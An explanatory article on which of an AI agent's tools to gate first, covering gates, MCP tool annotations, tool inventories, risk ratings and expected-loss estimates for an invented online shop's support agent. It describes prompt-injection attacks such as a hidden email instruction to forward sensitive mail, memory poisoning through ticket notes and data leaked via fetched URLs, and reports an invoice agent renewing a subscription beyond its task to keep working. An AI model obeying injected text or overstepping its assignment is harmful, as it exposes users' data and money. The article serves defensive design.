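# Deciding which of an AI agent's tools to gate first

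## What an agent's tools do and what a gate is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. A language model alone only produces text. To look up an order or refund a customer, it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that read from an outside system or act on it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, puts most tools into two groups. Data tools fetch information by, for example, querying a customer database, reading a PDF or searching the web. Action tools do things like send an email, update a customer record or hand a ticket to a human.

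Once an agent has action tools, a mistake by the model can move money or lock a customer out of an account. Organisations therefore put checks, known as gates, in front of some tool calls. They can't check every call with equal care, so they must decide which tools to gate first. That decision depends on what happens during a call.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop's software sends the message to the model with a list of the available tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain description and its arguments, which are the values to fill in when calling it. The model then outputs a tool call containing the refund tool's name, an order number and an amount.

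No money has moved yet. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a manual for developers, explains that the model supplies only a structured request, which the developer's own code must execute. The shop's code contacts the payment system and presents a credential, a key or token that identifies the connecting account and its permissions. The payment system checks the credential, makes the refund and returns a result. The code passes the result to the model, which either writes to the customer or makes another call. This loop can run many times in one task, and a single reply can contain several calls, so whatever checks the calls has to handle each one separately.

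Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to AI agents. The call follows the same path, except that the agent's software sends it to a server that an outside company may have written. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the standard, requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. A Microsoft article on securing MCP points out that the protocol covers finding tools, calling them and handling their responses, but has no layer that decides whether a particular call should run. Whoever deploys the agent has to add that layer.

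### Where a gate sits

A gate is a check that runs before a tool call takes effect. In the refund example, it runs after the shop's code receives the call and before that code contacts the payment system. The check has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the call | Example with the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs as the model wrote it | A small refund for a lost parcel goes through |
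| Alter | The software changes the arguments and runs the new version | The model asked for more than the customer paid, so the software cuts the amount to the order's price |
| Hold | It waits for approval | A large refund waits for a supervisor |
| Refuse | It does not run | A refund to a card that never paid for the order stops here |

Products name these outcomes differently. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a system for writing and enforcing such checks that is still in public preview, uses "transform" for alter, "escalate" for hold and "deny" for refuse. It adds "warn", which lets the call run and records a warning. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds "guide", which cancels the call and gives the model feedback for another attempt. In Anthropic's toolkit, too, the model receives the reason for a refusal and may adjust its approach. Designers of gates therefore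 have to expect that a model will often respond to a refusal by trying another way.

A gate checks each call to a tool, so it can allow some calls and block others. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The gate reads the recipient's address in the call's arguments and blocks messages to external addresses, but allows messages to colleagues. A shop could similarly gate refunds by amount.

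The gate can also break. In Microsoft's specification, the gate refuses a call if the check hits an error, and a call that needs approval stays blocked if no approval system is available. Engineers call this failing closed. If calls went through when the check crashed, an attacker would have a reason to crash it. Anthropic's toolkit has a related safeguard for organisations with several layers of rules. Even when a custom check returns "allow", the rules that deny a call or send it to a person still apply.

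### Side effects, reads and writes

A side effect is any change that a tool call makes to a system, an account or another person's knowledge. The refund changes the account balance. An email to a customer changes what the customer knows, and deleting the message from the shop's outbox will not undo that.

A read-only tool returns information and has no intended effect on the system it queries; checking a parcel's delivery status is an example. A write tool creates, changes or deletes something, as when the support agent adds a note to a ticket or changes a delivery address. A destructive write removes or overwrites what was there. Deleting a customer's account is the obvious case, but so is replacing an old address in a database that keeps no history. (MCP servers can attach labels of this kind to their tools, though the standard tells clients to distrust labels from servers they do not trust.)

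Reversibility is how completely and quickly someone can undo an effect, and how much effort or money that takes. A wrongly closed ticket takes a moment to reopen. A cancelled order may be recoverable only while the warehouse still has the goods, and recovering a refund that went to the wrong person means asking that person to return it.

A read can be irreversible even though it changes nothing in the system. A sensitive read returns personal, confidential or secret data, such as a customer's home address and payment history, and nobody can make a recipient forget it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one on its own. But it has already read the records by then, and the data could still leave by any other permitted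 route.

### How a call goes wrong

Sometimes the model makes a mistake, such as confusing two orders, inventing an order number or reading a complaint about a late parcel as a request to cancel. Good design prevents some of these mistakes, so no gate has to catch them. OpenAI's developer manual recommends against having the model fill in arguments that the software already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, the code can give the order number to the refund tool. The model may still issue a refund it shouldn't, but it can no longer choose the wrong order.

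The other cause is prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions that it may follow as if its user had given them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, describes a typical attack in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A personal assistant can access a mailbox to summarise incoming messages. An attacker sends an email telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The mailbox's owner asked for a summary and never sees the attacker's instructions. OWASP also uses the term for direct attacks, in which a malicious user types the instructions. A support agent faces direct attacks every day because anyone with a grievance or a stolen account can write to it.

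How often prompt injection succeeds in practice is unclear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's August 2026 list ranks it first for the third year running, but a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

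The uncertainty matters less when designing a gate, because a limit on refunds stops an excessive refund whether the model made a mistake or an attacker steered it. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the founder of the list, who similarly argues that security should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around it. The cause does affect which tools to prioritize. Errors occur wherever the model is weak, but an attacker looks for the most damaging call available, so a tool's typical use is a poor guide to its danger.

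### Why a credential or a prompt is not enough

Two protections are usually in place before anyone builds a gate, but neither is a substitute for one. The outside system checks the agent's credential, and the agent's prompt (the standing instructions for how the model should behave) contains rules.

OpenAI's enterprise guide illustrates the limits of credentials with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor may be approved and the price within the payment limit, so the renewal would pass the payment system's checks. But renewing means entering a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do. A credential establishes that an account may use the payment system, but the system cannot check whether a payment is part of the agent's task.

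The risk of using a credential can also change while the credential stays the same. Microsoft's example is a token for the chat service Slack. An agent can safely use it to post a meeting summary, but the same post becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Conventional access control checks only whether the credential may call the resource, not what the agent has read. A gate can check both if the surrounding software records what the agent has read and passes that record to the gate.

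The prompt is a weak place for a rule such as "never refund more than $100" because the rule reaches the model in the same stream as the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. The model has to work out which passages to obey, and it can get this wrong. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees security services at Amazon's cloud division AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". If the prompt tells an agent to show each user only what that user may see, a persuasive user can get it to reveal more. They recommend limiting the database query itself to the user's permissions, so that the forbidden records never reach the model. AWS and Microsoft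 both have an interest in selling or spreading control systems, but the argument rests on how models take in text, not on either company's authority.

Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad calls the model proposes, which leaves the gate fewer to stop. But they can't limit the harm a bad call does. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a coding agent that, while fixing a bug, finds text in the code repository telling it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block those changes, and the agent should have permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time following the attacker's instructions, but the harm won't reach production.

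### Removing a tool before gating it

OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, meaning that a system can take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP traces it to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

The shop's support agent could have all of these problems. Its developers wanted it to read customer records, but the connector they installed can also delete them, which is excess functionality. The connector has excess permission because it logs in to the database with an account that can see every customer, when the agent needs to see only the one it is talking to. And if the agent deletes an account as soon as the model proposes it, without anyone's confirmation, it has too much autonomy.

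A gate mainly addresses autonomy. Removing functions and access the agent doesn't need addresses the other causes, and should come first. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that every person or program should have only the access its task requires. For the mailbox assistant, OWASP suggests a mail tool that can't send, a login limited to reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" personally. The first two would have stopped the forwarding attack without asking the user for anything. OWASP's list of remedies also starts with keeping the available tools to a minimum and puts human approval later.

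A tool that the agent doesn't have needs no rule, reviewer or monitoring, and the agent can't be tricked into calling it by hidden instructions. A shorter list also helps the model choose correctly. OpenAI's developer manual recommends starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions, though it calls the figure a soft suggestion. The manual also describes loading rarely used tools only when the model searches for them, which shortens the list but leaves those tools available to the agent.

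If the shop removes the function for deleting records but leaves an open-ended tool that runs any command on the server, the agent may still be able to delete records. OWASP therefore recommends narrow tools, such as one that can only write files instead of one that can run any command. It also recommends setting permissions in the outside system itself, so that the system blocks deletions the agent isn't allowed to make.

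### Why some tools have to come first

The agent needs the tools that remain after this pruning, but some of them are dangerous. OWASP recommends checking every request to an outside system against a policy. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny, under which the software refuses any call that no rule allows. Following this advice literally would mean gating every tool on the first day, so there would be no order to decide.

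Sending all calls through one checkpoint takes less work than writing the rules and reviewing the calls it holds. Engineers need time to write rules for each tool, and a good rule for refunds requires knowing what refunds the shop makes, to whom and how often. A person must also read the held calls, and a supervisor with hundreds of routine address changes in the queue will have little attention left for the one odd refund among them. Rittenhouse and Johnson reserve human review for high-impact actions, whatever the model's stated confidence, and let low-impact, high-confidence actions run unattended.

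Users also have limited patience, and a customer who asks where a parcel is will not wait for a supervisor to approve the lookup. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed alternatives. A gate on a harmless tool can therefore make the organisation less safe as well as slower, because an employee who gives up on the company's agent may paste customer records into an unapproved one, where none of the company's gates apply.

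The guide advises heads of security to set priorities by potential impact, judged by what an agent can affect, which actions it can complete without another decision and how hard the effects are to reverse. Applying that test to a single tool requires knowing what the tool can change, which is often hard to tell from its name. For example, the connector that the shop installed to read customer records could also delete them.

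## Listing the tools and what each one can change

An organisation has to find its agents before it can list their tools. That includes pilots, because a pilot that runs on live customer records can do as much damage as a finished product. OpenAI's enterprise guide tells heads of security to record every deployment, including pilots, with its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take.

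The next step is to split each connector into single actions. A single approval for "the ticketing system" would cover searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service, which carry different risks. Each action needs its own row in the inventory. If a tool takes an argument that can be "read" or "delete", each value needs its own row.

For connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a script can produce a first draft of the inventory by requesting each server's list of tools. The MCP standard allows a server to split this list across several pages, so a script that reads only the first page may miss tools. A server may also offer different tools to different credentials, so the script should use the agent's own credential, not an administrator's. Tool names are unique only within one server, so if two servers each offer a tool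 called "search", the inventory has to record which server each one belongs to.

This draft will have gaps, because many agents also have tools, such as a command shell, that are built into the program that runs them and never pass through an MCP server. Someone has to look for these in the agent's code and settings. Tracing credentials back to the programs that use them can reveal other gaps. For instance, the shop's payment system should have a list of the keys it has issued, and a key that nobody can match to a known program may belong to an unlisted agent.

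### What to record about each tool

Each row needs to name the tool's owner, who decides whether a change to the tool is acceptable and can have the tool switched off. It also needs to list the credential the tool uses and what that credential permits, which is often more than the tool is supposed to do. OpenAI's guide advises against shared credentials. If refunds and order lookups use the same key, for example, the shop can't revoke it to stop bad refunds without also stopping the lookups.

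The expected effect should describe what the call will change, including the worst change that the credential allows. For example, "replaces the delivery address on any customer's account" is specific enough for a reviewer to judge, but "updates customer details" is too vague. The destination is whoever receives the data, message or money. For a read, this often includes the company that runs the model, since the tool's result goes to the model as text.

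The list should give the procedure for undoing each effect and any time limit on it, because the word "reversible" leaves out too much. A database administrator may be able to restore a deleted record from last night's backup, but will lose whatever the customer changed this morning.

The table below is an inventory for an invented support agent at the online shop, which also sells goods on behalf of outside sellers.

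| Tool | Owner | What its credential can reach | Expected effect | Destination | Way to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_help_articles` | Help-centre editor | Published articles only | Returns articles that anyone can read | The model | Nothing to undo |
| `get_customer_record` | Customer data manager | Any customer's record | Returns name, address, orders and payment history | The model and the company that runs it | None once the data has left the shop |
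| `add_internal_note` | Support manager | Any support ticket | Adds text to the ticket | Staff, and the agent when it next opens the ticket | Delete the note |
| `update_address` | Support manager | Any customer's delivery address | Replaces the old address | Customer database, then the warehouse | Re-enter the old address before the next parcel leaves |
| `send_customer_email` | Support manager | The shop's outgoing mail | Sends text in the shop's name | Any email address | None, though a correction can follow |
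| `issue_refund` | Finance manager | The shop's payment account | Sends money to a customer | The customer's card or bank | Ask the customer to return it |
| `change_payout_account` | Finance manager | Any seller's bank details | Replaces the account that receives the seller's earnings | Payment system, then a bank | Restore the old details before the next payment |
| `grant_role` | Head of IT security | Permissions of any staff account | Gives an account new powers | The account that receives the role | Remove the role, then trace and repair what its holder did |
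| `delete_customer_record` | Customer data manager | Any customer's record | Removes the customer's details and history | Customer database | Restore a backup, if one exists |

Some of these calls cause harm later. A wrong payout account harms nobody until the shop next pays the seller, perhaps two weeks after the agent made the change. That leaves time to correct it, but the payment will look routine because the payment system is sending the usual sum to the account on file. The harm from `grant_role` is also delayed, since it depends on what the account's holder does next.

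`add_internal_note` can also affect the agent's later behavior, because the agent will read the note when it next opens the ticket. An attacker who persuades the agent to copy hidden instructions into a note may influence a conversation that the attacker has no part in. OpenAI's guide calls this context and memory poisoning and lists it among the attacks to test for.

### The labels that MCP servers attach

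A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label its own tools, which gives whoever fills in these rows a starting point. The standard has had four yes-or-no annotations for this purpose since March 2025. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog explains what they mean and how clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, can use them.

| Annotation | What it describes | Value if the server omits it | What a client can do with it |
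|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding something | True | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside people, sites or systems | True | If true, check the result for untrusted content |

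By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A missing label should therefore lead to extra confirmations without reducing safety. But many servers don't label their tools, and some clients apply the defaults more strictly than others.

Clients most often use the annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses them in its approval decisions. Other uses were rare when the blog post appeared, and no client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed the annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which limits an agent to tools that read from the code-hosting service. Only about 17% of users enable this simple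 protection. The figure is hard to interpret because some of the other users need their agents to write and some may never have looked at the setting.

Even accurate labels are too coarse for ranking. In the shop's inventory, `search_help_articles` and `get_customer_record` would both count as read-only, though one returns public articles and the other returns a person's payment history. The standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a server could accurately label `grant_role` as non-destructive because it adds a permission. `update_address` would count as destructive because it overwrites the old address. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore ask before the agent corrected a postcode, but not before it created a new administrator.

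The labels may also be false, since a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised the problem when the annotations were first under discussion, asking how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, depending on the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is closer to Hosmer's position and says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Most clients, however, trust any server that has been installed, so they trust one that someone downloaded to try out as much as one the company wrote.

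If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the worst result of believing the label is an unnecessary check. A read-only label needs evidence, because it is a reason to check the tool less. An engineer can read the server's code, or run the tool on a test account and compare the data before and after. The best option is to give the tool a credential that can't write, because that limit will hold even if the label is wrong or the code changes later.

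The annotations haven't changed since the blog post and remain optional. The current version of the standard came out on 28 July 2026, and its list of changes includes none to tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, lists four related proposals, all in draft. One would add labels for trust and sensitivity, and another would let a client check a particular call before making it. The group can only recommend changes, so for now an organisation has to keep its own record of how sensitive the data is and how to undo each effect.

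### Tools that no label fits

Some tools are so general that their names and labels give almost no indication of what a call will do. One example in the MCP standard is `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query written in SQL, the usual language for instructing databases. The query might count yesterday's orders or delete every customer record. Both would be text in the same argument, so an annotation fixed in advance has to cover the worst query the tool might be given.

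A command shell and a browser have the same problem, and the browser is especially awkward for the shop. If the agent's browser is logged in to the shop's administration site, the agent can issue a refund or change a seller's bank details by clicking buttons there, without calling `issue_refund` or `change_payout_account`, so gates on those tools would not be triggered. OpenAI's guide similarly warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

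The row for a general tool therefore has to describe what the tool's environment lets it do. If the database account behind `execute_sql` can only read the orders table, the tool can only read orders, whatever query the model writes. If the account has administrator rights, the row has to include deleting the whole database. For a shell, the row should cover the files it can open, any keys saved in them and the network addresses it can reach. Sometimes an accurate row shows so much risk that the organisation replaces the general tool with a few narrow ones.

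Other tools can make changes even though they appear only to read. Opening an email can mark it as read, so the employee who should have answered it misses it. Fetching a web link can use up a one-time download or confirm a subscription. An SQL query that looks like a search can call a stored function that changes data. Testing a tool on an account with realistic data will reveal many of these effects if someone checks for changes as well as looking at the tool's output.

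A read can also send information out. A tool fetches a web page by sending the page's address to the site, and an address can contain any text. Suppose an attacker uses hidden instructions to make the shop's agent open a page on the attacker's site, with a customer's phone number added to the end of the address. The site's server records the number when the request arrives, even though nothing in the shop's systems has changed.

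Web searches send out the text of the query, and MCP calls send every argument to the server, which an outside company may run. For this reason, the MCP standard recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call. Even a tool named `fetch_page` can send messages if the model can choose both the destination and the text, so the inventory's destination column needs an entry for reads as well as writes.

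### How well tools sort into classes

A company with hundreds of tools may want to have a language model sort them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this for 177,436 tools and checked the results against human judgement. The tools came from public MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers and kept 19,388, created between November 2024 and February 2026, after removing duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly describe their tools.

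Claude Sonnet 4.5 then put each tool into one of three classes. Perception tools access and read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, analyse data or ideas. Action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

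That is good enough for a first draft of an inventory, but at the same rate, a model sorting 50 tools would disagree with a human reviewer on nine or ten of them. The overall figure also combines writes misclassed as reads with reads misclassed as writes, and the first mistake is the one likely to leave a write without a gate. A reviewer short of time should therefore start with the tools the model classed as reads.

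Stein also compared how many tools fell into each class with how often people downloaded them.

| Class | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These belong to the general-purpose group, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the group's downloads were of tools that can act. General-purpose tools are hard to identify consistently. Six people who judged whether servers were general-purpose agreed with the model only 72% of the time (kappa 0.3).

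The two-thirds figure is based on downloads, which record installations rather than tool calls, so it can't show that two-thirds of what agents do now changes something. Stein took the download counts from NPM and PyPI, two libraries that programmers install software from, and could match only 3,854 of the servers to them. The study counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers one search tool and four editing tools, installing it adds four uses of action tools, even if the agent only searches.

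Download counts can also understate use. An agent that runs for months from one saved copy counts once, and a connector hosted by a vendor may not count at all. Stein cautions that the figures might mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. About 90% of the server downloads were for software development and other IT work, so the figures mostly describe that part of the market. Still, they show that developers increasingly install servers that can change things. A company can count the calls in its logs to see how often its own agent writes, and the count is worth adding to each row of the inventory.

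The three classes are also too broad to set priorities by, since `add_internal_note` and `delete_customer_record` are both action tools. Stein suggests that future classifications could separate actions by how long their effects last, how reversible they are and how much depends on them.

### When a tool changes after approval

An inventory describes the tools as they were when someone wrote it. A connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update or start sending data somewhere new, which is called capability drift. OpenAI's guide recommends treating any meaningful change to a tool's actions or arguments as a security matter, and keeping the new path gated until the tool's owner has reviewed it. Meanwhile, the shop could keep using the connector's approved reads.

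To do this, the software needs a saved copy of the approved tool list, with descriptions and arguments, to compare with what the server offers now. An MCP server can notify clients when its list changes, but the standard only recommends this, and a client has to subscribe to receive the notices. The July version also lets servers specify how long a client may reuse a saved list, which is five minutes in the standard's example. A gate shouldn't depend on the notices. It can check each call against the approved copy and refuse any tool or argument that isn't there.

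Comparing lists won't catch a change in what a tool does if its name and description stay the same. If the shop runs the server itself, it can stay on a version that its engineers have reviewed. If an outside company runs the server, that company can replace the code at any time, so the shop has to rely on limits outside the server, such as a read-only credential. It is unclear how often any of this happens, and Stein's study can't provide a rate because it didn't follow changes to individual servers.

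Drift can also start inside the organisation. An administrator may widen a database account's permissions to fix an unrelated problem, and every tool that uses the account can then do more. Or the shop may start storing dates of birth in its customer records, and `get_customer_record` may then return them too, although nobody has changed the tool, the server or the credential. OpenAI advises reviewing an agent again when it gains data access or autonomy, as well as when it gains a tool.

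## Ranking the tools, and why those that change things usually come first

The quickest way to rank the tools in an inventory is to rate each one's risk as low, medium or high. OpenAI's practical guide suggests basing the rating on whether the tool can write, how reversible its effects are, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then determines what happens before a call, so the software might pause a call to a high-risk tool for an automatic check or pass it to a person. The guide recommends that people oversee actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, at least until the organisation has more confidence in the agent.

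Someone who knows the shop's systems could rate its nine tools in an hour. `grant_role`, `change_payout_account` and `delete_customer_record` are clearly high risk, and `search_help_articles` and `add_internal_note` are clearly low risk. Refunds, emails and address changes fall in between. `get_customer_record` is harder to rate. It can't write and moves no money, so it looks harmless on half of the factors, but nobody can undo a leak of the data it returns. OpenAI offers its factors only as examples, and a shop that holds personal data should add data sensitivity to them.

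The guide doesn't explain how to combine the factors into one rating. Averaging them can hide a dangerous property among several harmless ones. If the rating is based only on the worst factor, every email is rated high because nobody can unsend it.

### What an agent can complete without another decision

OpenAI's later guide for heads of security defines three concepts that make the ratings more precise. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access or do, and everywhere it can send data. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with current controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. OpenAI applies these concepts to whole deployments, but they are just as useful for a single tool.

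The credential behind `issue_refund` gives access to the shop's entire payment account. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, one bad call can lose at most $100. But the agent can call the tool repeatedly, and if it issued 200 refunds of $90 before anyone looked, the shop could lose $18,000. Requiring a supervisor to approve refunds beyond a daily total of $500 would limit the loss without approval to $500 a day.

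With `grant_role`, a single call is enough, because its blast radius includes everything the account's holder might do before someone notices.

Only enforced controls should lower a rating. A limit that engineers plan to add next month doesn't count yet, and neither does an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be difficult to detect afterwards, because harm keeps growing until someone finds it. That is a reason to give `change_payout_account` a high rating, since the payment that follows will look routine.

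The danger can also depend on the arguments of a call. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the tools of an office assistant by reversibility, scope and privilege. Creating a calendar event rates L2, but L4 if the invitation goes to someone outside the organisation. Deleting a file rates L3, while sharing one, which gives someone new access, rates L5, the highest level of any tool in the set. All 14 read-only tools rate L0, the lowest level, so searching someone's mailbox gets the same grade as listing file names.

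### Rating a tool and rating an agent

Some organisations rate the whole agent instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the routes by which data can leave. A single 3 makes the agent High risk, however low its average. This rule is meant to stop many harmless properties from cancelling out a dangerous one.

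Seven typical agents illustrate the method. A decision-support system, which only advises people, averages 1.42 but is rated High because it may read regulated data. A transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, averages 1.25 and is rated Medium.

That result looks backwards because of the scoring, not the rule. Liu and colleagues gave the transaction agent a 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", and a 1 for reversibility, which means its actions are fully reversible. The rubric assigns a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions, so a stricter scorer would have rated the same agent High. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and that different users may reach different results.

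An agent rating helps an organisation decide whether to launch the agent and who has to agree. In this framework, a High rating can lead to outside validation or board approval. But an agent rating doesn't rank the agent's tools. The shop's support agent would probably be rated High because of the customer data it reads. Removing `grant_role` wouldn't change that rating, even though it might be the most valuable change the shop could make.

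The worst-score rule also leaves too many ties when applied to tools. Emails, refunds, role changes, payout changes, deletions and reads of customer records can all have effects that are hard to undo. Six of the nine tools would therefore be rated high, and the shop would still have to choose among them.

### The trouble with risk matrices

A common way to break such ties is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each side has a few bands, often numbered, and a tool's priority is the product of its two numbers. OpenAI's rating leaves out likelihood, but a team that wants more detail may well add it to make a matrix.

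Suppose the agent issues six bad refunds a month, at $120 each, and wrongly grants a role once every ten months, at $50,000 each time. On a three-by-three matrix, the refunds might score 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a product of 4. The role grants might score 1 and 3, for a product of 3. The matrix ranks the refunds first, although they cost an average of $720 a month and the role grants cost an average of $5,000.

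Anthony Cox showed mathematically in a 2008 paper that even well-drawn grids can produce such errors. A typical grid can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly fewer than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The worst case, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the paper, is when likelihood falls as impact rises. The grid's ranking can then be worse than a random one.

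An agent's tools tend to follow this pattern. A support agent, for example, searches help articles all day but rarely changes anyone's permissions. Cox's result is a good reason not to let a coloured grid settle a close decision, though whether a particular matrix of tools is worse than chance depends on the figures and the bands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that support for Cox's criticism has grown among scientists, engineers and managers. It also reports that matrices survive because people value them most when they have little or no data.

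### Estimating the loss in money

The alternative is to estimate the quantities themselves. Three numbers are enough for each tool:

- n is the number of calls in a month.
- p is the chance that any one call is harmful.
- L is the average loss from a harmful call.

The expected monthly loss is n × p × L. If a check stops a share e of that harm and costs c a month, the value of the check for each dollar spent is:

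n × p × L × e / c

A result above 1 means the check prevents more loss than it costs. The shop can count n in its logs. L should include the cost of repairs, compensation and staff time, as well as whatever the shop can't recover. The estimate of p is the least reliable of the three, and might start from test runs or from how often staff make the same mistake.

The table below applies the formula to the shop's nine tools. All figures are invented. The last column assumes that a person reviews every call, at $2 each, and stops 80% of the harm.

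| Tool | Calls a month (n) | Chance of harm (p) | Loss per harmful call (L) | Expected monthly loss | Loss prevented per $1 of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grant_role` | 20 | 0.005 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $100 |
| `change_payout_account` | 40 | 0.005 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $30 |
| `get_customer_record` | 20,000 | 0.00005 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0.04 |
| `delete_customer_record` | 30 | 0.01 | $4,000 | $1,200 | $16 |
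| `send_customer_email` | 6,000 | 0.001 | $150 | $900 | $0.06 |
| `issue_refund` | 1,500 | 0.004 | $120 | $720 | $0.19 |
| `update_address` | 1,000 | 0.005 | $60 | $300 | $0.12 |
| `add_internal_note` | 8,000 | 0.002 | $2 | $32 | Less than $0.01 |
| `search_help_articles` | 40,000 | 0.0001 | $1 | $4 | Less than $0.01 |

Reviewing 20 `grant_role` calls a month costs $40 and prevents 80% of a $5,000 expected loss. That saves $4,000, or $100 for every dollar spent. The saving per dollar is $30 for payout changes and $16 for deletions. Reviewing any other tool costs more than it saves.

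Those three tools account for 90 of the 76,590 calls (0.12%) but 70% of the expected loss. A supervisor would see about three calls a day.

Reading customer records ranks third by expected loss, above deletions, but the agent does it far too often for a person to check each call. Reviewing all 20,000 reads would cost $40,000 a month and prevent $1,600 of loss. Each review costs $2, while the expected loss per read is ten cents.

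When a check costs the same for every call, as a person's time does, the number of calls cancels out of the formula. This review is then worth its cost only if the expected loss per call, p × L, exceeds $2.50. Deletions have an expected loss of $40 per call. The next tool, `issue_refund`, has an expected loss of 48 cents, so the order doesn't depend on a small difference.

The number of calls matters again for an automatic rule, because the rule costs about the same however often it runs. If a rule for customer records cost $200 a month and stopped half the harm, it would prevent $5 of harm for each dollar spent. The tool that reads those records therefore needs protection early, but the protection should be an automatic rule.

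### How much the guesses matter

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p, and the shop can't learn it from its logs in any useful time. With 20 role changes a month and a 0.005 chance of harm per change, a year would produce about one harmful call, and possibly none.

But a range for each p is enough to show whether the shop's decision would change. If every p were ten times lower, reviewing role changes would still return $10 per dollar spent, payout changes $3 and deletions $1.60. Review is worth its cost as long as at least one call in 20,000 is harmful for role changes, one in 6,000 for payout changes, and one in 1,600 for deletions. If every p were ten times higher, refunds and address changes would also be worth reviewing, at $1.92 and $1.20 per dollar, but the same three tools would still rank highest.

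Of the three, deletions have the weakest case for review. If p were ten times lower and the reviewer stopped only half the harm, review would just break even. A good backup could also take deletions off the list. If restoring a deleted record cost the shop $200 in total, the return on review would fall to 80 cents, and it would make more sense to spend money on the backup than on a reviewer.

The cost c should include building the gate as well as staffing it. Adding $500 a month for engineering to each of the three gates would reduce the returns to about $7 for role changes, $4 for payout changes and $1.70 for deletions. Each gate would still return more than it costs, though the one for deletions could reasonably wait.

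An average hides how large each loss is. An expected loss of $5,000 a month from `grant_role` means a $50,000 loss about every ten months. A large company can absorb that, but a small one might not survive it, so small companies should give rare, large losses more weight than the formula does.

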